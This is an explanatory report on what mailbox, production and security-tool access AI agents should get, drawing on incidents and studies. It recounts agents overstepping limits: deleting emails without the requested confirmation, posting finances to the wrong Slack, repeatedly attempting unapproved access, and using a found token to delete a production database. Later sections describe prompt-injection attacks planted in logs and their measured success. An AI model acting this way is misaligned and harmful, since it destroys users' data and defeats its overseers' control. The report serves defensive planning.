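In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence group, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking, and she could not stop it from her phone. In her post on X, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, she described running to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb".

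The extent of the loss is unclear. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts it at hundreds of emails, but AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* reports only that the agent tried to delete them. The public evidence comes mainly from Yue, although she had little to gain from a story that embarrassed her.

Yue suggested that her main inbox had been too large for the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* links this to *context compaction*, in which software shortens the text a model is working from as it nears the maximum length. An instruction given at the start can be lost in the process. Yue had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

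Her task only required the agent to read her email and make suggestions. With a read-only credential, it could not have deleted any messages, even if it lost her instruction. If it had also needed to file messages, Gmail's `gmail.modify` scope would at least have sent deleted ones to the trash, where she could have recovered them.

In the second case, read-only access did not prevent the harm. Shane Mac, chief executive of XMTP Labs, used Grok Bot, which xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes as a team of always-on agents that work across a user's apps and inboxes. Mac told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that appears in Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, that he gave an agent named "Personal CFO" read-only access to his bank accounts. A separate agent, "Chief of Staff", was linked to his company's Slack. In October 2026, an employee alerted him to a Slack message showing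 his account balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring bills.

The reports differ on how this happened. Mint says the agent confused chat groups with similar names. According to Heaton, Mac had told it to report to a group called "My Personal Exec Team", but it posted in a company channel called "Exec-team". Heaton adds that all of Mac's agents shared the same connections. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, an Austrian news report, says the finance agent had no access to Slack and passed the data to the agent that did. It also says other executives could see the figures for about two hours.

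Mac first wrote that nobody had prompted the agents to do this, but later wrote that the agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". He said the Grok Bot team had told him they had fixed the problem. None of the accounts involves an outsider.

The bank permission worked as intended, since no money moved. But the agent chose the wrong audience, and an email agent has to choose an audience whenever it fills in the "To" field. Names are an unreliable way to identify recipients. Another user in Mint's report asked an assistant to keep the guest list for her son's party, and it merged the entries for two children with the same first name. If Mac's finance agent could have sent email only to his own address, a similar name elsewhere would not have mattered.

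Agents may also read a mailbox when nobody has asked them to. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that two Grok Bot agents made 31 unapproved attempts over five days to reach services including Gmail, Slack and GitHub. One employee rejected the bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon. The bot agreed to stop offering but resumed its attempts the next morning.

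The figures come from NewCore, a security company whose own gateway blocked all 31 requests, so it had a commercial reason to publicise them. But NewCore says xAI confirmed the cause, a background check-in feature. xAI now lets organisations switch the feature off, but it is still on by default. A malicious email could therefore reach an agent at night, when nobody is watching what it does.

### From reading one label to changing the rules

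An organisation can use these cases to decide which mailbox permissions are worth granting. The table lists seven permissions, starting with the easiest to justify.

| Grant | Useful work | Worst outcome | Limit that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read selected labels | Summarise newsletters, extract figures from invoices | The agent leaks everything under the label, or passes a false instruction to its user | A connector that returns only those labels, and no open web access |
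| Read all mail | Search old correspondence, prepare for meetings | Years of mail leak, and reset messages open other accounts | A read-only permission, used on request, with security messages kept elsewhere |
| Draft | Prepare replies for the owner to check | The owner sends a false or indiscreet draft without reading it | No send permission on Microsoft; on Gmail, a connector without a send tool |
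| Send to known recipients | Send reports to a team, answer routine internal questions | Confidential material reaches the wrong colleague, or a colleague obeys a false request | A fixed list of addresses that the agent cannot edit |
| Send to anyone | Answer customers, arrange meetings with outsiders | The agent sends out confidential files or commits fraud in the owner's name | A mailbox with no private mail in it, and a cap on messages per hour |
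| Delete | Clear out unwanted mail | Records disappear, including evidence of misuse | Moves to the trash or a review folder, with a cap per run |
| Change forwarding rules | Very little that a person couldn't do in a minute | Copies of future mail go to an outsider unnoticed | No grant; a person makes the change |

For most office assistants, reading email on request and drafting messages are enough. The owner still saves most of the time spent searching and writing, and mistakes in a draft do little harm if the owner reads it before sending. An organisation that also wants the agent to send email could begin by letting it send only to the owner, which is enough for daily summaries and reports like Mac's.

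An agent that can read all of a user's mail can also read password reset links and login codes, which can give it access to the user's other accounts. A connector can try to hide these messages by sender or subject, but services word them differently and some will get through. Even a permission that withholds the text of messages can expose codes, since some services put them in the subject line. It is more reliable to move the recovery address for important accounts to a mailbox the agent cannot read, and to replace emailed codes with an authenticator app or a physical security key.

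A list of known recipients offers little protection if attackers can easily get onto it. If "known" includes everyone the owner has ever written to, an attacker needs only one reply to join the list. A list of colleagues, or of addresses a person has entered by hand, is much harder to get onto. Ordinary software should check the full address against the list, because a display name or a domain that differs by one letter can fool a model. The list won't stop an agent from sending the wrong file to someone on it.

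Deletion comes late in the table, even though much of it can be undone from the trash, because an agent that follows an injected instruction might delete the message that contained it and the warnings that would have alerted the owner. For routine tidying, the agent can move messages to a folder that the owner empties. No ordinary assistant needs Gmail's full-access scope, which Google tells developers to request only if their app must delete mail immediately and permanently.

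A forwarding rule can do lasting damage because the mail platform runs it without the agent. If an organisation discovers an attack and revokes the agent's credential, the rule keeps sending copies of emails until somebody finds it. A filter that hides security warnings would also persist. Google reserves some of the most sensitive settings, including who can manage a user's mail, for administrators, but filters come under the ordinary settings scope. An assistant that only handles messages should not have that scope.

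### Giving the agent its own mailbox

An organisation can avoid many of these difficulties by giving the agent a separate address, because mail platforms can confine an agent to a mailbox but not to a label. If people forward only the messages the agent needs, even a broad permission exposes little. A rule that automatically copies incoming invoices to the agent's mailbox has much the same effect as a label-limited scope, which Gmail lacks. The owner sets up this rule, and the agent cannot change it.

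A separate mailbox for the agent starts with no history and receives no password resets for the user's accounts. Its messages carry the agent's name, so recipients can see that they are dealing with an agent. On Microsoft's platform, an administrator can give the agent's application full access to that mailbox only, provided no organisation-wide grant remains in Entra. Giving the agent its own Gmail account limits its access in the same way, as long as nobody has also connected the agent to a person's account.

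This arrangement suits agents that process invoices, answer customers or arrange meetings. It is less useful for an assistant that mainly searches somebody's old mail, since forwarding ten years of correspondence would recreate the original problem. The mailbox also fills up, so messages need to be deleted after a set period.

Outsiders can still write to an agent that has its own mailbox unless the organisation restricts incoming mail to colleagues, and even a colleague may forward a malicious message. The agent can also harm the people it writes to. A report in the AI Incident Database describes MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent whose anonymous operator wanted to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not stop the agent from publishing an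 article attacking the person who later wrote the report. The operator left it running for another six days. An agent with its own mailbox therefore still needs limits on whom it can write to and how much it can send.

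## How much access to production systems should an agent have?

An organisation can keep an email agent out of its staff's mail by giving the agent its own mailbox. The nearest equivalent for an agent that works on software is to confine it to staging, the developers' test copy, and keep it out of production, the live system that holds customers' real data. A *deployment pipeline* is the series of automated steps that tests a change and puts it into production. A *backup* is a copy of data kept in case the original is lost.

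An agent that can reach only staging can do little lasting harm. But staging and production may share a cloud account, and a staging token may also give access to production.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted its production database. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the deletion the next day. On 28 April a Railway engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave the provider's side. Put together, the two accounts give this sequence:

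1. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging.
2. It hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected.
3. It set out to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
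5. The agent sent a single delete request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. Railway's software checked the token and deleted the volume immediately, with no request for confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database. Its backups disappeared with it, and by Crane's account the whole deletion took nine seconds.

The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars but the rental firms no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the data, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday, about two days after the deletion, he reported that Railway had recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor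 goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but it did not do this for volumes deleted through its API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API are now kept for 48 hours too.

### Where the accounts differ

Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Crane had already answered critics who made the same point, and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes his reply, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Abdelwahab and the changelog both support Crane, since they describe a token that the agent found on a developer's machine. The distinction hardly matters for access control, because somebody let the agent read the files on that machine, which gave it access to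 every credential in them.

They also disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* lists an account token that gives access to everything, a workspace token, and a project token that works in one environment of one project. Crane therefore seems to have been wrong about environments but largely right about operations, because the three types differ in which resources they give access to, and none is limited to a single job such as managing domains. Only the sign-in route for third-party apps lets a user approve permissions for a particular app.

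I believe the data was recovered, although no outsider has checked, because Crane confirmed it himself only a day after publicly attacking Railway. Abdelwahab states that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Crane's first post described three months of bookings as gone, and many later summaries repeat this. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written record, still lists "significant data loss", whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions the recovery.

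The recovery was still lucky. It came from "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site in case a data centre fails. Ten days before the deletion, another customer had asked whether any such copy existed of a volume he had overwritten. *Volume accidentally overwritten* (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026) reports that Railway's support bot answered that the company had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves. Customers cannot include a backup in their recovery plans if the provider's support channel tells them it does not exist.

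### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a written confession, and most of the press coverage featured it prominently.

The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted. A model asked to explain itself generates a plausible answer from the text in front of it, which here included the record of its commands, its standing rules and an accusation. It can restate facts from that record correctly, but it has no memory of a motive to consult, and it would probably have given an apologetic explanation whatever had led to the command. The agent also confessed to breaking a rule that, as quoted, did not cover what it had done. The rule concerns destructive commands in git, the program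 developers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command.

The request itself is better evidence, and both sides have published it. It shows that the agent used a token with production access to delete a volume that no one had told it to delete. Given the task, it is reasonable to guess that the agent mistook the volume for a staging one, but this is unconfirmed. Either way, a token that could not delete production data would have prevented the loss. Crane similarly writes that system prompts are advisory and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

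### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025 customers in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China lost the use of Cost Explorer, which shows what they spend on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, attributed the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. The sources added that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, treating them as an extension of that person, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. Gizmodo notes that Kiro's changes normally need two people's approval.

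According to TechTarget, the report appeared late on 19 February 2026 and Amazon disputed it the next day. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured *role* (a set of permissions that a cloud platform attaches to a person or program). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that the event was extremely limited and that no customer had enquired about it.

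The two versions partly agree. By calling the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, Amazon conceded that they were involved. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The versions still differ on whether the agent's part in the event matters.

The role was too broad on either account. If Amazon is right, no tool should have a role that lets it delete a customer-facing environment, so the company should narrow the role for agents as well as people. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent inherited an engineer's authority and used it without the usual second check, so Amazon should give agents a narrower role than the engineers who run them. The accounts differ only on whether permissions that are safe for an experienced engineer are also safe for that engineer's agent.

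I think the sources are more persuasive on this point, even if Amazon is right about the configuration. Any tool could have deleted the environment, but some may have been more likely to do so than others. An engineer usually knows what runs in an environment and would hesitate to delete it over a routine fault, while the experiments on overreach found agents using powerful tools after a few ordinary errors. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

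Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error, but it is weak evidence against that claim, because companies also introduce peer review to catch human mistakes. Both accounts call for some caution, since the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro, which it sells. The sources also described a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder it had also said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. These statements can both be true if the incident affected only the company's internal systems.

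The argument resumed in March over a different set of outages. Fortune (2026), drawing on CNBC and the Financial Times, reported that internal Amazon documents had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon maintained that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. The deletion looks suspicious, but whoever made it may have been correcting an error.

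### How often agents damage production

In July 2025, before PocketOS reported its deletion, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, said that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a coding experiment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable", according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*.

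In the second half of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished television season, which had taken months of work. The server held a finished product rather than a live service, but the harm was of the same type. The show could not air, which suggests nobody had a usable copy elsewhere.

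In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) count 344 cases of damage by agents in organisations, including 188 in which an autonomous system did direct harm without an outside attacker. They gathered 7,246 public reports dating from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, and then reviewed the results by hand. They did this work for Cyera, a company that sells data security.

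The count of 188 cases is shaky. Halamish and Tokarev divide the cases into three categories that add up to 218, and they do not explain the difference, though some cases may belong in more than one category. They list three separate incidents that each produced a bill of $47,000, which may be one story counted more than once. Some cases rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub. Halamish and Tokarev still described part of Crane's data as permanently lost a month after he reported that it was back. They also retell the Kiro story without Amazon's denial.

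Even a complete and accurate list of incidents could not give a rate, because nobody has counted the agents that did no damage. Sixty-five deletions would be alarming in ten thousand agent sessions but trivial in ten billion. The trend is just as hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. More companies were using coding agents by then, but people had also become more likely to recognise and post about such incidents. Halamish and Tokarev also expect that organisations keep many incidents quiet and never notice others, which would make the count too low.

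Collections of incidents are more useful for showing the kinds of damage that occur. Of the 137 cases that Halamish and Tokarev class as real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or code, 30 service interruptions, 23 silently incorrect records and 19 financial losses. Since a missing database is much easier to notice than a false entry, silent errors probably deserve more attention than their share suggests.

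A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. The survey was commissioned by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The figure would count a firm where an agent once opened the wrong folder the same as one that lost a database.

Agents have deleted data at companies that thought they were protected, including Crane's. This evidence can't be used to estimate how likely an organisation's own agent is to delete something this year. An organisation that could not survive the loss of its database should therefore choose its controls as if an agent will delete it once.

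### Tokens for one environment

The first control is to give the agent a credential that works only in staging. The provider's software will then reject any request the agent makes to delete a production volume, even if the agent has misidentified the volume. Railway's project tokens work this way, since each can authenticate requests to only one environment.

However, a staging token alone would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent searched the files it could read until it found a more powerful token that nobody had given it. An organisation therefore also has to run the agent somewhere with no production credentials, such as a separate virtual machine, and search that machine for forgotten tokens before the agent starts. The organisation should revoke any it finds, since copies may exist elsewhere.

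Staging must also not connect to the production database or share a storage volume with production. Otherwise, a token limited to staging can still damage customers' data. Developers also like to test on copies of real records, which means a leak from staging exposes customer data. Testing on invented records avoids this.

Binding a token to an environment does not restrict what the token can do there. If PocketOS had used a project token for its production domains, the agent might still have found it and deleted the production database. Akamai's cloud has the same limitation as Railway. Its *Delete a volume* shows that a token needs only the ordinary read-and-write scope for volumes to delete one permanently. To let an agent change production without letting it delete anything, an organisation may have to put a connector in front of the provider's API and leave out the delete function, as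 with a mailbox.

Railway now recommends that agents connect through its own MCP server. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can access, and the tokens are short-lived and never stored in a file on the developer's disk. This removes the weakness that the PocketOS agent exploited. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the PocketOS agent could also run its own commands.

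### Delayed deletion

With *soft delete*, a system hides deleted data but erases it only after a set period, so that someone can restore it in the meantime. This protects against mistakes by people as well as agents. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes deleted the wrong one with the same API call that the agent later used. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reports that the volume held the company's production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window for restoring data applied only to deletions made on the website. Railway therefore knew before the PocketOS deletion that API deletions lacked this protection.

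Forty-eight hours is short. If an agent deletes a little-used volume at six on a Friday evening, the window closes at six on Sunday, 15 hours before most staff return to work. Some services allow longer. *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, from the computer-vision company Roboflow, describes a trash that keeps items for 30 days but lets a user empty it to delete them immediately. If an agent's credential also lets it empty the trash, the delay won't stop an agent that is trying to free up space, so the permission to delete items permanently should belong to a different account.

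Delaying deletion can also cause problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer complained that he could not deploy a replacement volume because the deleted one still counted towards his storage limit, and he asked for a way to force the deletion. An agent could easily meet the same obstacle and might then look for a way to force the deletion itself. Paying for spare storage is cheaper than risking the data loss this could cause.

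An organisation should also practise restoring deleted data, so that it finds any problems before it has to recover something important. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer reattached a deleted development database within the recovery window but still could not open the files, which held only test data.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

Soft delete for volumes does not help when an agent overwrites data or deletes rows inside a database, because the volume itself has not been deleted. Recovery then depends on a backup that the same mistake cannot destroy.

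PocketOS's backups failed this test. Railway's documentation had included a one-line caveat in February 2026, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups," but Crane had not seen it. Railway's guide for Postgres, a widely used database program, repeats the warning and adds that the backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against the loss of the volume. To protect against that loss, it recommends *logical dumps*, files containing everything needed to rebuild the database on another machine.

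A job that runs outside the agent's environment should make these copies and store them in a separate account for which the agent has no credentials. The job should be able to add copies but not change or delete existing ones, so that an agent that took over the job could not erase earlier backups. Some providers sell this as a service. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes copies stored independently of the volume, in vaults with an option to prevent deletion.

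The more often an organisation backs up its data, the less it can lose. With a nightly copy in a separate account, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing. How long the copies are kept also matters, particularly for errors that go unnoticed. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If an agent starts writing false prices into a database and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily copy contains the error, and the company has to go back to a weekly one.

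### What to grant, and with what limit

The table runs from the permissions that are easiest to justify to those that are hardest.

| Grant | What can go wrong | Limit that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Read metrics, such as load and error rates | Very little | A read-only credential, which can stay in force |
| Read logs | Logs can contain passwords, customer details and text that outsiders wrote | Software that strips out secrets first, and no open web access |
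| Change staging | The change reaches production through something the two share, or runs up a large bill | A staging-only token, invented data and a spending cap |
| Propose a change for review | A hurried reviewer approves a harmful change | The agent cannot approve or merge its own proposal |
| Read customer data | The agent leaks the database, or slows the live service with a heavy query | A separate read-only copy with personal details masked, and a cap on rows |
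| Deploy | A faulty version reaches every customer | Reviewed changes only, through the pipeline, to a few customers first, with an automatic return to the last version |
| Delete | Permanent loss of data | Only temporary resources that the agent created itself |
| Alter permissions | The agent removes the other limits | No grant; a person makes the change |

The first four grants are enough for most coding agents. The agent can investigate a fault, write a fix and test it, and a person can then spend a few minutes reviewing the fix instead of hours doing the whole job. An agent that only monitors a service needs no write access.

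Outsiders can write in logs. A web server typically records the addresses that visitors request, so a stranger can put an instruction in the log by requesting an address that contains it. An agent that reads logs and can also deploy code is open to prompt injection from anyone on the internet.

Read access to customer data deserves more caution than write access to staging, because an organisation can rebuild staging in an afternoon but cannot undo a leak of customer data. An agent can investigate many faults without real records, and when it does need them, it can usually work from the few rows concerned.

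An organisation can easily let an agent deploy changes by accident when it meant only to let it propose them. Railway can deploy automatically whenever someone pushes code to a chosen branch of a GitHub repository. If that setting is on, an agent that can write to the branch can change production without any Railway credential. To prevent this, the organisation has to either protect the branch on GitHub so that only reviewed changes can enter it, or turn automatic deployment off. Railway's "restricted" environments do not prevent it, because they hide logs, metrics and settings from ordinary members but still let them trigger a deployment by pushing code.

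The pipeline also has its own credentials, often stronger than its users'. An agent that can edit the pipeline's instructions can make it run a command that the agent's own token would not permit, so the pipeline is another confused deputy. Changes to those instructions should therefore count as changes to permissions, even though they look like ordinary code.

Some organisations will want an agent to act on production when a service fails overnight and the on-call engineer is asleep. The safest action to allow is a rollback to the previous version, because people have already reviewed that version and customers were using it the day before. The agent should have a tool that can only do this and cannot change the database's structure. Restoring old code does not bring back a column that the new version deleted, so a deployment that removes data belongs under "delete" in the table, whatever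 the pipeline calls it.

Deletion can be safe when the agent is removing something it created. If it creates a test server for a task, it may delete that server afterwards, provided ordinary software first checks a label that only the provider's system can write. A name beginning with "test" is not enough, because an agent may be wrong about what a name refers to.

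## How much access to security tools should an agent have?

A coding agent can do most of its work on a test copy of a system. A security agent has to work on the live one, because that is where intruders are. It works for the *security operations centre* (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions and responds to them. The team relies on four kinds of tool:

- A log platform collects records from across the organisation and raises an alert when they match a detection rule. It is often called a SIEM, for security information and event management.
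- Endpoint software runs on each laptop and server. It can stop a program or *isolate* the machine, which cuts it off from everything except the security team's console.
- The identity system checks logins for the whole organisation and can disable an account.
- Automated response runs a fixed series of steps, called a playbook, when a particular alert fires.

Security tools have some of the highest privileges an organisation grants. Endpoint software needs administrator rights on every machine it protects, and whoever controls the identity system can lock out anyone, including the people who would repair the damage. Even read access is sensitive, because logs routinely contain credentials, internal addresses and user data (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026, *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*).

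Permission checks also help less with security tools than they do in production. An organisation almost never wants an agent to delete its live database, so it can withhold that permission. But disconnecting machines from the network is part of a security agent's job, and the request looks the same whether the machine is infected or is a healthy one running the payroll.

### One alert through an agent

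*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of an alert about a successful but harmless login to a mail server from inside the network. The paper's system, AIDA, divides the investigation among several model-driven roles.

1. **Collecting logs.** The agent searches for related activity and finds seven successful logins to the same account within three minutes. This takes read access to the log platform. If the search is too narrow, nothing visibly goes wrong, but the agent decides without the evidence it needed.
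2. **Judging.** This step needs no further access. The first role concluded, with a stated confidence of 95%, that the logins were an attack, because they came too fast for a person. A second role, which saw the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, objected that there were no failed logins and none from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. A third role accepted the objection.
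3. **Closing or escalating.** The agent needs permission to change the alert's status. Escalating a harmless alert costs an analyst some time. Closing a real one can let an attack continue, since nobody may look at it again.
4. **Containing.** AIDA stops at the decision, but an agent with response tools could go on to isolate a machine or disable an account. If it had acted on the first verdict, an employee could have lost access to email and everything else that login opens, all because a mail program had reconnected.

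The example also shows why a model's stated confidence is a poor safeguard on its own. A rule that let the agent act whenever its stated confidence was at least 90% would have allowed the mistake.

### How often agents close alerts about real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues gave 1,247 alerts to five common agent designs, all running GPT-4.1. The agents had to find their own evidence by searching a working log platform. A recorded attack produced 225 of the alerts, and ordinary activity produced the rest. The best design wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70.2%.

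The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. More reasoning did not fix this, and the simplest design, which made at most three searches and then answered, did best overall. In two of the designs, the model reviewed its own decisions, which corrected 41 wrong decisions but made 211 correct ones wrong.

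AIDA wrongly closed only seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one, which makes sense because nobody checks the closed alerts.

The 3.1% figure may make AIDA look better than it is, though. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Ordinary software that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks, slightly more than AIDA. But nobody would have known to choose those rules in advance, and AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario with different attacks. AIDA's performance also depended heavily on the model. The same design worked about as well with one small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, but missed most attacks with another, Llama 3.1 8B.

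Other tests have produced much better scores. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly. But half of those alerts were real attacks, a far higher share than most security teams see. On a second set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 missed one of the five attacks.

A supplier may instead quote the share of closed alerts that were harmless, which was 99.3% for AIDA. This figure means little without the proportion of alerts that were real attacks. Closing every alert unread would have scored 82% on the same sample, and would score 99.9% at an organisation where one alert in a thousand is real. A buyer should ask what share of real attacks the agent closes. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that autonomous functions close more than half of the cases in its managed service, which has over 60,000 customers. The article includes no figure for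 how many of those closures were wrong.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found a similar problem in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A model removed 90% of the false alarms it was given but dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Canale then used ordinary software to limit which alerts the model could close. The software sent alerts with a high risk score straight to analysts and let the model close the others only if its confidence was at least 90%.

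Under this policy, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model closed none of the 25 it was allowed to decide on. Twenty-five cases are too few to rule out an error rate of around 10%, and the model closed four attacks in another set of simulations. The policy is still worth copying because it prevents the model from dismissing the alerts an organisation would least want to miss.

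### Containing the wrong machine

Containment errors are easier to notice than wrongly closed alerts because they stop someone from working. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured these errors in simulated incidents in which an intruder moves from a phishing email to stealing data. Each of four models faced 40 incidents and could query logs, read emails, isolate machines, block web domains and reset user accounts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

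| Model | Incidents in which it contained something | Incidents with at least one wrong target | Share of the first that included a wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but for every ten right actions they also took about four against things that were not part of it. Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it investigated for longer and had the lowest rate of incidents with a wrong target. As the last column shows, most of that advantage came from acting less often. When it did act, it was about as likely as the others to target something harmless.

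These figures are not reliable estimates of a current product's error rate, because the sample is small, developers have since released newer models, and the prompt gave examples of how to use each containment tool, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Still, the models checked trusted evidence about a target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. An organisation can enforce that check with ordinary software that blocks the agent from isolating a machine until it has retrieved that machine's records.

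The harm from isolating or disabling the wrong target varies widely. Isolating an office laptop stops one person's work, while isolating a server can stop a service for every customer. Disabling a program's account can break whatever depends on it, sometimes hours later. An attacker can also exploit an agent that takes these actions too readily, by planting evidence against a healthy server so that the organisation's own agent shuts it down.

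An agent can isolate the right machine and still not have dealt with the intrusion. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models disk snapshots of ten compromised computers, along with the alerts that security software had raised. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to, but had trouble finding intrusions that had raised no alerts. No model found and fixed everything on any of the computers. A person should therefore decide when an isolated machine goes back on the network, even if the agent was allowed to isolate it on its own.

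### Evidence that an attacker wrote

Outsiders choose much of the text that a security agent reads, as they do with a web server's log, and these outsiders are often the attackers the agent is looking for. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that when a provider records this text faithfully, as it should, the text reaches every program that reads the log. An attacker can therefore put a message in front of the agent just by carrying out the attack.

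Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested how well text injected into logs can mislead a language model. They generated synthetic logs, added one of four kinds of injected text to the malicious entries, and asked GPT-4o mini to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Each combination covered 120 malicious entries. A plain order to disregard earlier instructions, the crudest injection, never got a malicious entry classified as harmless. Text that falsely claimed authority succeeded 68% of the time when the prompt had no defences.

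Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. Text that imitated the structure of the log succeeded in 96% of cases without defences and in 38% when the model could only choose from fixed templates. The corrupted summaries usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely called it harmless outright, so a filter that looks for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. An analyst who reads only the summary can therefore miss an attack that is obvious in the raw log, even though many organisations would regard summarising as the safest job for an agent.

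Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of text, the strongest defence reduced the success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. Pandey and Bhujang used one small, older model and gave it no tools, so current products may resist better. Barnes's experiment, with newer models and working tools, produced similar results. Barnes counted an injection as successful if the model called a tool using something that appeared only in the injected text, such as a machine's name. Obvious injections succeeded in at most 7% of cases, but ones written to fit the situation succeeded in 15% to 25%.

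Screening the logs with another model helps but slows the agent down. Koutidis and colleagues put such a screen in front of a security agent. The screen caught 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs and blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines, but it raised the median call time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Most of the hostile inputs came from general collections of harmful requests, which weren't written to mislead a security analyst, so the screen might catch fewer of the false claims that worked best on GPT-4o mini.

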